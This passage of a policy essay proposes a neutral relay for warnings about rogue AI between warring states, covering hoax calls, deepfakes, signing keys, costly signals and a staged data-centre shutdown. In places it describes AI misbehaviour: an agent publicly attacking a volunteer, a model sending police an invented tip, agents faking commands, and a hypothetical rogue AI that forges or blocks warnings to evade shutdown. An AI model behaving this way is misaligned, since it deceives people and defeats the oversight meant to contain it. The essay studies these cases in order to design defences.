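The agent whose wrong goal produced only an alert was a coding agent that had researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Of the ten, this case is the closest to a wartime detection claim, because the operator and model would be unknown in a war too.

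The criteria also treat a state's AI weapon and a runaway AI in much the same way. The espionage case went straight to escalation, as a developer's loss of control would. This helps a neutral deciding whether to forward a warning quickly, because the neutral can act before anyone has established who is to blame. The recipient would still have to establish that before trusting the sender's proposed remedy.

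Gomez and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call detection asymmetry. Before an AI does any harm, developers can see nearly all the warning signs, but they have the least reason to report them. The Sony case suggests that governments are not much more willing to share what they know.

### A worked example

Evidence that an AI has gone rogue will rarely amount to proof, so the recipient has to decide how much each piece should change its view. One way to do this is Bayes' rule, which starts with the odds that the claim is true. For each new piece of evidence, it multiplies those odds by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

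The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the recipient initially sees a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the enemy has lost control of an AI, and thinks that otherwise the enemy is directing the AI itself. The neutral first delivers logs that show an AI agent at work. Inspectors then confirm that the enemy has switched off several of its own military data centres.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
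|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Logs show an AI agent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| The sender has shut down first | 50% | 5% | 10 | 15 to 4 | 79% |

The logs are weak evidence because an AI weapon would produce similar ones, and they are weaker still if the AI might have tampered with them. The shutdown is much stronger evidence, because a sender that was directing the AI would have little reason to give up computers it needed in a war. If the inspectors found that the sender had refused to switch anything off, the probability that the claim is true would fall from 27% to about 16%.

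Multiplying the ratios works only if the second piece of evidence adds information the first did not, so two sets of logs from the same server should count as little more than one.

The probability at which the recipient should act depends on how bad a needless response would be compared with ignoring a true warning. If a needless shutdown would be twice as bad, the recipient should shut down its data centres only when the probability that the warning is true is above two-thirds. If a needless disconnection from outside networks would be only a third as bad, it should disconnect them when the probability is above a quarter. With these numbers, the recipient would disconnect its data centres after reading the logs and switch them off after the inspectors had reported.

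## How could a warning be forged or abused?

A government that disconnects its data centres after reading its enemy's logs is assuming that the enemy really sent them, and sent them honestly. Either assumption could be wrong. There are four main dangers:

- An outsider, such as a militant group or a third country, forges a message from one belligerent to the other.
- A belligerent sends a warning it knows to be untrue, so that its enemy will switch off useful computers.
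- A belligerent dismisses a true warning as a trick.
- The rogue AI imitates one of the governments or blocks the channel between them.

### The hoax call of 2008

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, a man who said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the people behind the attack. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, senior staff put the call through without the usual checks, which were to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry and the diplomatic mission, and then call back.

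Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert, and fighters flew patrols with live ammunition. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied having called Zardari. The alarm lasted about 24 hours. The caller had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reports that Pakistan's information minister insisted the call had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that investigators said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant with a secret mobile phone in a Pakistani jail. They said he had first rung Mukherjee's office claiming to be Zardari, and Indian officials had started checking his story. The investigators concluded that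 the call from the Indian ministry was part of that check. If they were right, India's attempt to verify one hoax call helped make another look genuine. Pakistan's military spokesman did not believe the report.

Asking India directly did not settle the matter either. According to American cables cited in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, an Indian official told US diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had made the call, then corrected herself two days later. The American ambassador suspected that she had assumed the call took place after seeing talking points for a possible one.

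### Copied voices and borrowed introductions

AI has since made impersonation easier. In mid-June 2025 someone used an AI-generated voice to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. According to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, the impostor used the messaging app Signal and left at least two voicemails. On 3 July the State Department warned all its embassies and consulates, without naming a suspect.

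Video is no safer. Trend's *Deepfakes emerge as key tool in hybrid warfare* cites an Azerbaijani cybersecurity official who described a Zoom meeting in May 2026 at which a Singapore businessman saw fabricated images of the prime minister, the president and others. The discussion covered the real crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and the fraud cost at least 4.9 million Singapore dollars.

A prank call to OpenAI is closer to what could go wrong with a neutral intermediary. Two Russian pranksters posing as Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, talked to three of the company's national security staff for 17 minutes with their camera off. According to Mint's *Russian pranksters trick 3 senior OpenAI officials in 17-minute call* (2026), a real Ukrainian official had believed their request and helped with the introduction. Two of the staff said they had met Umerov before,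 yet still seemed to think they were speaking to him. A neutral intermediary that vouched for a caller without checking could easily mislead a government in the same way.

### Crypto AG and neutral equipment

The United States and West Germany secretly bought the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG for $5.75 million, according to the National Security Archive. The purchase later gave the United States an advantage in the Algiers negotiations with Iran that Algeria, the go-between, presumably knew nothing about. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that both Iran and Algeria were using Crypto machines. President Carter often asked Bobby Ray Inman, the head of the National Security Agency, how Tehran was reacting to the latest messages, and Inman said he could answer about 85% of the time.

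The Americans had read Japan's cipher in 1945 by breaking it, but Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, had sold its customers weak machines. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee GPDel, found that Swiss foreign intelligence learned in 1993 who owned the company and later used the weaknesses itself with American consent. It also found that the intelligence service had told none of the earlier defence ministers about the operation. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility. A Swiss minister could therefore have sincerely but wrongly assured a foreign government that the machines were safe.

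The committee pointed out that Switzerland's neutral image helps companies based there, which gives foreign spies a reason to use them as cover. Each belligerent therefore has good reason to encrypt its warnings on equipment it has built or inspected itself, and to let the neutral carry only the encrypted message. Someone who can read a message can't always forge one, but a government that had bought sabotaged machines could hardly be sure which weaknesses they had.

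### Lies and disbelief

A false alarm can work even when the enemy knows who sent it. According to American pilots, Iraqi crews in the 1991 Gulf War sometimes switched off their radars when they heard a pilot announce that he had fired a radar-seeking missile, even if he hadn't. The bluff worked because many earlier announcements had been true. A similar bluff about a rogue AI might be legal, since the 1977 Protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists misinformation among the permitted ruses of war.

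Fear of such tricks also leads governments to reject true warnings. In April 1941 Winston Churchill sent Stalin a note about German tank divisions moving towards southern Poland. He attributed the news to a "trusted agent" because Britain did not want to reveal that it was reading German ciphers. Stalin suspected that Britain, which badly needed an ally, was trying to draw him into the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. Britain and the Soviet Union were not fighting each other in 1941, so a warning between belligerents would probably meet even more suspicion.

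### When should the recipient believe it?

Let *p* be the chance that the warning is true, *L* the loss that a shutdown would prevent if the warning is true, and *C* the harm that a shutdown would cause. A recipient that shuts down suffers *C* either way but avoids *L* only if the warning is true, so it should shut down if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100 and *C* is 40, it should shut down only if *p* is above 40%.

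A bare message takes almost no effort to send, so a government that has found a rogue AI and a government that only wants its enemy's computers off would both send one. Suppose 25 governments would send such a message, and five are honest and 20 are lying. The recipient can't tell them apart, so *p* is 20% and *p* × *L* is only 20. It should therefore leave its computers on, which means it can be reasonable to dismiss a warning that is true.

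A sender can make its warning more credible by first switching off comparable systems of its own and letting the neutral intermediary check. Economists call this a costly signal, because most liars would lose too much by copying it. An honest sender loses relatively little, since it needs to clear the AI from those machines anyway. Suppose there are five honest senders and 20 liars. If a liar would lose 40 units from the shutdown and only one of the 20 expects a military advantage worth more than that, the other 19 have no reason to go through with it, which leaves five honest senders and one liar.

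The table shows this case and two in which the signal fails. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the sender does | Honest senders | Liars | *p* | *p* × *L* | Act if *C* is 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends only a message | 5 | 20 | 20% | 20 | No |
| First shuts down systems at a cost of 40 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 83 | Yes |
| First shuts down spare systems at a cost of 5 | 5 | 18 | 22% | 22 | No |
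| Shuts down systems at a cost of 40, but 12 liars would gain more than that from a surprise attack | 5 | 12 | 29% | 29 | No |

"Comparable" therefore has to mean comparable in what the systems are worth to each army. An army that plans mostly on paper could switch off as many chips as its enemy and lose far less. The shutdown also has to last, since an army could spare its computers for an hour on a quiet night.

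Some honest governments could not safely go first. If two of the five honest senders needed their computers to hold off an attack, they would send only a message, and the recipient could not tell them apart from the 19 liars who did the same. The value of *p* for a bare warning would then fall to about 10%, so costly signals would make these two true warnings harder to believe while making the other three easier to believe.

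If *C* is greater than *L*, the recipient should refuse to act even on a warning it knows to be true. This would happen if, for example, it thought a shutdown would lose it the war and put *C* at 120. The sender would then have to ask for something less than a shutdown.

A government could also abuse a true warning. It might lose control of an AI, switch off its own infected machines, and then ask its enemy to switch off far more than the AI could be using. Its own shutdown would be good evidence of the danger but would not justify the size of the request. The recipient would have to judge separately each data centre it was asked to switch off.

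### If the AI interferes

A rogue AI could benefit from deceiving both governments. It might forge a warning that led engineers to switch off the computers they were using to hunt for it. A false all-clear could be even more useful to it, because both sides would be eager to restart their machines. It could also delay a true warning to give itself time to spread.

There seems to be no public case of an AI imitating a government on its own initiative. But an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip, and OpenAI's agents put fake commands in their own transcripts. An AI on a foreign ministry's network might not need to imitate anyone, because it could change a warning before officials signed it.

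If the AI blocked messages, this would be hard to recognise during a war, when bombs cut cables and governments refuse calls. Silence could mean that the AI had stopped a message, the enemy was ignoring the line, or nobody had sent anything.

### What the safeguards can do

Governments can best protect against outside forgers by exchanging cryptographic keys before a war. Each keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public one. The sender signs the warning with its secret key, and the recipient uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone, including the neutral, alters the message on the way. A time and a serial number in the message also stop a forger from sending an old warning again. The governments should hand over the public keys in person, since a forger could replace keys sent over a network it controlled.

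Signing keys don't prevent forgery if someone steals the secret key, or if an AI controls the computer on which officials write and sign messages. A simple signing device that never connects to a network would help, as long as officials read the message on the device's own screen before signing.

Sending the same warning by two separate routes makes it harder to block, and a forger would have to get into both. But the routes must really be separate. In 2008 Pakistan seems to have treated a call from the Indian ministry as confirmation, when Sheikh's hoax had probably prompted that call. Two neutrals that rented the same cable or relied on the same official could give similarly false reassurance. If the two versions differ, the recipient should treat neither as authentic until it has checked with the sender.

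An ambassador who delivers the warning in person can bypass a compromised network, and a minister who knows the ambassador doesn't have to judge whether a voice recording or video is real. But the ambassador could still pass on a forgery that entered the chain earlier, as the Ukrainian official did with the pranksters' request. Personal delivery also requires someone to be there, and the Swiss had no ambassador in Tehran for much of the 2026 war.

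In a call-back, the recipient contacts the supposed sender using contact details it already holds and asks whether the message is genuine. This would probably have exposed Sheikh within minutes. It works only if the person who answers knows the facts, which the Indian official on 1 December did not. It also adds delay. If a message takes four hours to pass through the neutral intermediary, the question and answer add eight hours, during which an AI that doubles every 12 hours would grow by about another 60%. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an emergency that leaves the two governments only minutes to respond. A direct line could be faster, but Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, point out that the telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

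Regular test messages, like the hourly ones on the Moscow-Washington hotline, show when a channel is broken or blocked. An AI could still let the tests through and block a real warning, so the two kinds of message should look identical from outside, with the same encryption and length. A missed test is only a reason to try another route, because a power cut could have caused it.

Finally, the neutral can limit itself to confirming who sent the message. In 1945 the Swiss said little more than that the Japanese minister had handed over a text at a certain time. This limit keeps the neutral out of arguments about the evidence, and it means the neutral hasn't vouched for anything untrue if the warning turns out to be false. Karson and Koh recommend a similar restriction for a US-China channel, which would carry technical facts but no accusations about who was responsible. The recipient may still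 read more into the statement than the neutral intended, especially if it has trusted that neutral for years.

A lying government can satisfy all these checks. It holds the right keys, can use both routes and send a real envoy, and will confirm the lie when the recipient calls back. The checks may even make the lie more persuasive, because they rule out forgery by anyone else. To judge whether the government is lying, the recipient has only the costly signal, whatever evidence inspectors can find, and the sender's record. If a government were caught lying, its enemy would be less likely to believe its later warnings, but it might accept that to win a decisive battle. The neutral could punish it by refusing to carry its messages, but then the enemy would not receive the next warning even if it were true.

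## What would a neutral relay for rogue AI warnings look like?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a neutral to relay warnings about a rogue AI between enemies. The closest design is the direct US-China channel for AI incidents that Karson and Koh recommend. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, backs a global compact on extreme AI risks with "collective response mechanisms", but he doesn't mention a neutral go-between. The relay described here therefore combines parts of the older cases with parts of the proposals for direct channels. Some of those parts have worked separately, but nobody has tried them together.

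### The agreement

Two governments could create the relay in peacetime by signing a special agreement with each other, or by each making the same written promises to the neutral host, as Iran and the United States did with Algeria in 1981. Separate promises are probably better, because a government that broke one would also offend the host. The text should state that it applies in wartime, since lawyers disagree about which treaties survive a war between the parties.

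Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements before an AI crisis, with the scope and main obligations fixed early and the rest written as modules that governments can match to the emergency. Their example is an American-led plan to phase down certain refrigerant gases, drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016. For a wartime relay, the two governments could sign the part of the agreement on carrying messages now and keep the part on shutdowns in draft.

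The host's mandate could be limited to delivering sealed messages, or it could extend to vouching for who sent them, and then to sending inspectors. The host should deliver messages and vouch for senders from the start. Inspections should need fresh consent for each incident, so that a government can refuse inspectors without losing the relay. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. The inspectors should therefore check only whether listed machines are off.

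Karson and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from their channel. That rule would not work between belligerents, because the recipient will often suspect that the sender is behind the AI. The host should carry any message in the agreed form and leave the two governments to argue about blame.

### The message

Karson and Koh suggest building a standard notice from existing lists, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. A wartime warning would need extra fields. The host has to read only the first three, and the sender can encrypt the rest.

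| Field | Content | Can the host read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Serial number, time sent, time by which the sender wants an answer | Yes |
| Sender | Issuing office and digital signature | Yes |
| Urgency | A level from 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Behaviour | What the AI is doing, and how sure the sender is | No |
| Traces | File hashes, network addresses, the weakness the AI exploits | No |
| Own action | What the sender has already disconnected or switched off | No |
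| Request | Named data centres, the step wanted, and for how long | No |
| People | Who gives the order at each end, and who carries it out | No |
| Exceptions | Systems that should stay on, such as hospitals | No |
| Aftermath | Orders, payments or attacks the AI has already set off | No |

Existing shutdown laws show why the message should name the people who have to act. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), South Korea's rules let the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown from another agency, the AI's provider or its user, so nobody knows in advance who will have to act. The EU's AI Act requires that a system can "come to a halt in a safe state" but doesn't define a safe state. Two armies should agree on terms like this beforehand. "Disconnected" could mean that no data leaves the building, and "off" could mean that the building's power use stays below an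 agreed level.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching off an AI may not stop a process it has started, because people and other systems may already have acted on its output. The field on the aftermath is for such cases. If the AI has sent false orders to an ammunition depot, the army needs to know about them even after every copy of the AI is off.

### Staff, drills and money

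The US government has a system called CRITIC for its most urgent intelligence. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the system dates from 1959, its cables automatically take precedence over other traffic, and State Department exercises aim to deliver one in under ten minutes. A neutral relay could adopt the same target. It would need duty officers at the host's office day and night. Filling one seat around the clock takes about five people, so keeping two officers on duty would require a staff of about ten.

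Each capital would also need a duty desk. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department for the American desk, with technical help from the government's AI testing centre, and the foreign ministry with the internet regulator for the Chinese one. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes easily disrupt military contacts. But diplomats can't shut down military computers, so a wartime desk would need an officer who can reach the people who run them. The US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Karson and Koh cite as a model, has a director from the State Department and a deputy from the armed forces.

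The two governments should choose a technical panel before they need it. Each could name three experts, and those six could choose three more, as with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. The experts surveyed in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues) trusted academics and civil society groups most and companies least, so universities are the obvious place to find panel members. The panel should give both governments the same list of the findings all nine members accept and the ones they dispute. It should not vote on whether an AI has gone rogue, because the inspectors in Korea split along political lines when they had to agree.

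It is harder to decide how much else the panel should share. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a technical body pass all its information to both the United States and China. That might suit a peacetime agreement, but in a war it would give each army the other's secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more suitable model, a trusted third party that reports only its general findings. It proposes that devices added to AI chips could eventually do this job, which would remove the need to trust a foreign inspector.

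*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and governments file "if-then" plans before a crisis. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the filer would do, and what resources it would use. Warring states would be very unlikely to reveal their full plans to each other, but each could file a short promise with the host, such as to answer a level 3 warning within two hours and a level 4 warning within one.

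The staff would send test messages every day, in the same sealed form as real ones. In peacetime, the two governments could also use the relay for minor incidents. The organisers should hold a yearly drill that wakes the actual officials at night, and in some years they should pretend that one host has disappeared.

Running the relay would be cheap. Ten duty officers at 200,000 Swiss francs each would cost two million a year. According to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*, Switzerland is spending six million on a two-day AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The panel, the meters and the inspectors would add to the relay's cost. Both governments should pay equal shares several years in advance, so that neither can shut the relay down by withholding money, and the host should accept nothing from AI companies.

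The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if one side rejects the host. No clause can make a government open a letter, but these could make rejection slower and more costly:

- A rejection takes effect after 30 days, and never while a warning is open.
- A reserve host, which both sides accepted in peacetime, then takes over.
- A side that rejects the reserve too must pick from five states the other side named when it joined.
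- Any other service the host provides for the two governments, such as carrying encryption keys for their direct line, ends on the same day.

The last clause may do the most, because governments seem to keep a go-between when they would lose something by dismissing it.

### Choosing a host

The best host depends on who is fighting. The scores in this table are rough judgements for a war between the United States and China.

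| Host | Access | Technical skill | Acceptability | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | High | Medium | Medium: it may adopt sanctions | Medium: it is courting AI companies |
| ICRC | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium: a failure could cost prisoners their visits |
| Singapore | High | High | Medium: American forces use its bases | Medium: it depends on both sides' trade and technology |
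| A Gulf state | High | Medium | Medium: several host American bases | High: large stakes in AI |
| A UN body | Medium | Low | Medium | Low, but both belligerents hold vetoes in the Security Council |
| A pair, one trusted by each side | High | Depends on the pair | High for messages, low for inspections | Medium: opposite loyalties may partly balance |

Switzerland has the most practice as a neutral intermediary, and some of its politicians want it to do more on AI. In inside-it.ch's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, proposes turning the country's test institute for cybersecurity into an independent examiner of AI, much as its Spiez laboratory examines chemical and biological agents. Switzerland also has its own openly available language model, Apertus, and a supercomputer, Alps. Members from all six parliamentary groups want the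 2027 AI summit in Geneva to focus on global AI risks, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

The Swiss government mainly wants the summit to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies, cash.ch reports. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told Blick that too much regulation could keep companies away (*Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, 2026). Switzerland could still relay warnings, but a government that hopes to host an American company's laboratory might hesitate to pass on a warning about that company's model.

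The ICRC scores worst on skill. It has also joined the UN in urging states to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. An army that relies on such weapons could argue that neither organisation is neutral about them. Wilkinson and colleagues think the UN also lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. But they suggest that its digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents, which would be a reasonable use of the UN even if somebody else ran the relay.

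*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the best case for Singapore. Tran argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI, influence passes to technically capable states in between that can certify and translate. Her cases are Singapore, South Korea and India, but she is writing about rules and standards in peacetime. In a war between the United States and China, Singapore would be the most plausible relay of the three. South Korea is an American ally that hosts American troops, and India has a border dispute with China. Beijing might still object to the American ships that call at Singapore.

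A Gulf state would have excellent access, as the Ukrainian and Iranian cases suggest, but its investments in AI companies could create a conflict of interest. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, so either state might have to relay a warning about a model from a company it partly owns.

Two hosts would probably be best for carrying messages, because either could deliver a warning alone. The United States might name Switzerland, and China might name Singapore or Pakistan. This arrangement would work badly for inspections if both hosts had to approve every finding, as in Korea, so the technical panel should direct the inspectors instead.

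Possible hosts could start preparing without the United States and China. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* calls for a coalition of middle powers, including Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states, to begin international work on AI without the two great powers. These states could not appoint themselves as a relay, but they could train duty officers and test the message form with each other.

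### A shutdown, hour by hour

Suppose states A and B are at war, and set up the relay with two hosts three years earlier. Each state has listed some of its data centres, allowed power meters in them, and let a few inspectors live in the country. The times are illustrative and rather optimistic.

| Hour | What happens | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers in A confirm that an AI is copying itself between data centres, and that copies are running in B | It may have been spreading for days |
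| 2 | A's government decides to warn B | The army objects to revealing a weakness |
| 3 | A disconnects its infected data centres, then sends a signed warning over the direct line and through both hosts | The AI changes the text before officials sign it |
| 3:10 | The hosts check the signature and deliver the warning | B has rejected one host, and the AI is blocking the other |
| 5 | B calls back, and A confirms the warning | Whoever answers knows nothing about it |
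| 8 | Both sides send file hashes to the panel, which finds matches | The AI has altered its files, or B sends none |
| 10 | B disconnects the data centres A named for six hours, and can renew this | B exempts computers it needs in battle, and the AI is on them |
| 14 | Both accept the draft shutdown terms, with four blocks of machines each, and A switches off its first block | They can't agree which blocks are worth the same |
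| 17 | Inspectors confirm that A's block is off, and B switches off its first | B decides that A is suffering more, and waits |
| 20 to 35 | They take turns, with a confirmation every three hours | Bombing cuts the meters or traps the inspectors |
| 38 | Inspectors confirm B's fourth block | B keeps that block running |

The weakest point is probably B's decision between hours 3 and 10. If B took as long as Tokyo did in 1945, about 52 hours, an AI that doubled every 12 hours would multiply about twentyfold. The later fear that A is suffering more is realistic too. Wilkinson and colleagues looked at the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and concluded that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting cooperation if it harms all the major powers equally.

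Dividing the machines into equal blocks limits what A can lose by going first. Let *V* be the value of all the machines A will switch off, *n* the number of blocks, and *c* the hours needed to confirm one block. A is never more than one block ahead, so if B cheats, A loses the use of machines worth at most *V*/*n*. The whole exchange takes 2 × *n* × *c* hours. With four blocks and three-hour checks, A risks a quarter of its machines and the exchange takes 24 hours. With eight, A risks an eighth, but the exchange takes 48 hours.

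Using more blocks therefore makes A safer but slows the shutdown. Confirming each block faster would reduce the delay. If the meters could do this in an hour, four blocks would take eight hours instead of 24, which is a good reason to install the meters in peacetime.

B is also tempted to stop before its last block, because A has nothing left to withhold. This matters less than it would in a prisoner exchange, since A can switch its own machines back on once it finds out, leaving B with a few hours of advantage. But A would risk restarting the AI by doing so. The two sides could reduce the temptation by making the final block small.

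Disconnecting the machines first makes a 24-hour shutdown tolerable, because copies inside a sealed building can't spread. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes this containment from removing the threat. His framework leaves out geopolitics, but one of its rules is very important between enemies: responders who relax containment before removing the AI are back where they started. He also warns that a hostile AI may leave dormant copies on other devices. Each side should therefore restart one block at a time and give the hosts notice. An inspector who objected would have to name one of the agreed grounds within a day, to prevent the kind of delay seen in the Black Sea.

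An enemy could use the list of data centres to choose targets. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that attackers hit large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 on the grounds that they supported a belligerent's military operations, and that the failures spread to banks and transport in countries that were not at war. The agreement should forbid attacks on a listed site while inspectors confirm that it is off, much as the Black Sea deal protected the grain ships. B might still prefer to bomb A's data centres rather than negotiate, but that would not remove the copies of the AI on B's own machines.

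### Objections

Two possible objections to a relay are that it could delay warnings and leak them. Delay is a weak objection because the sender would use the direct line at the same time, and the relay would matter only if nobody answered that line. The ten-minute target may be too optimistic, since the CRITIC exercises involve one government on its own secure network. But even an hour would be short compared with the time governments take to decide.

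Leaks are a more serious worry. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland's critical infrastructure faces cyberattacks almost daily, and other hosts would be tempting targets too. Encryption protects the contents of a warning, and daily test messages hide that a real one has gone out, so the objection fails against a host that only carries messages. It partly holds against a host that inspects, because neither measure helps once experts start comparing evidence.

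Another objection is that neutrals lack the expertise. A host needs only a few competent engineers to carry a message and check a signature, and reading a power meter takes less skill. Working out within hours whether an AI is acting alone is much harder. Wilkinson and colleagues would give government AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, and a neutral's institute could help here. But *Signals in the Noise* cautions that these institutes depend on political backing and on cooperation from companies. The first ones were in Britain, the United States and Japan, so China might well see the field's experts as belonging to the other side. The objection therefore holds for diagnosis, which the two governments would mostly have to do themselves.

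Governments may also refuse to show their evidence to anyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years. When the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, each checked the other from outside, with satellites and other intelligence. A relay could work in a similar way. A belligerent could keep its logs, send only file hashes, and use its own satellites to look for signs that a large data centre had shut down, though it could not spot a small hidden cluster this way. A refusal to share evidence would therefore block any plan for a neutral to judge the full evidence, but a shutdown could go ahead without that judgement.

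The last objection, that belligerents will refuse a standing body once war comes, is valid. Russia turned Switzerland down in 2022, and the reserve host and the 30-day delay work only if the government rejecting the host honors the agreement it signed. A direct line has the same weakness. If one government refuses every host, the other can still try the direct line, broadcast its warning publicly, or switch off its own machines first.
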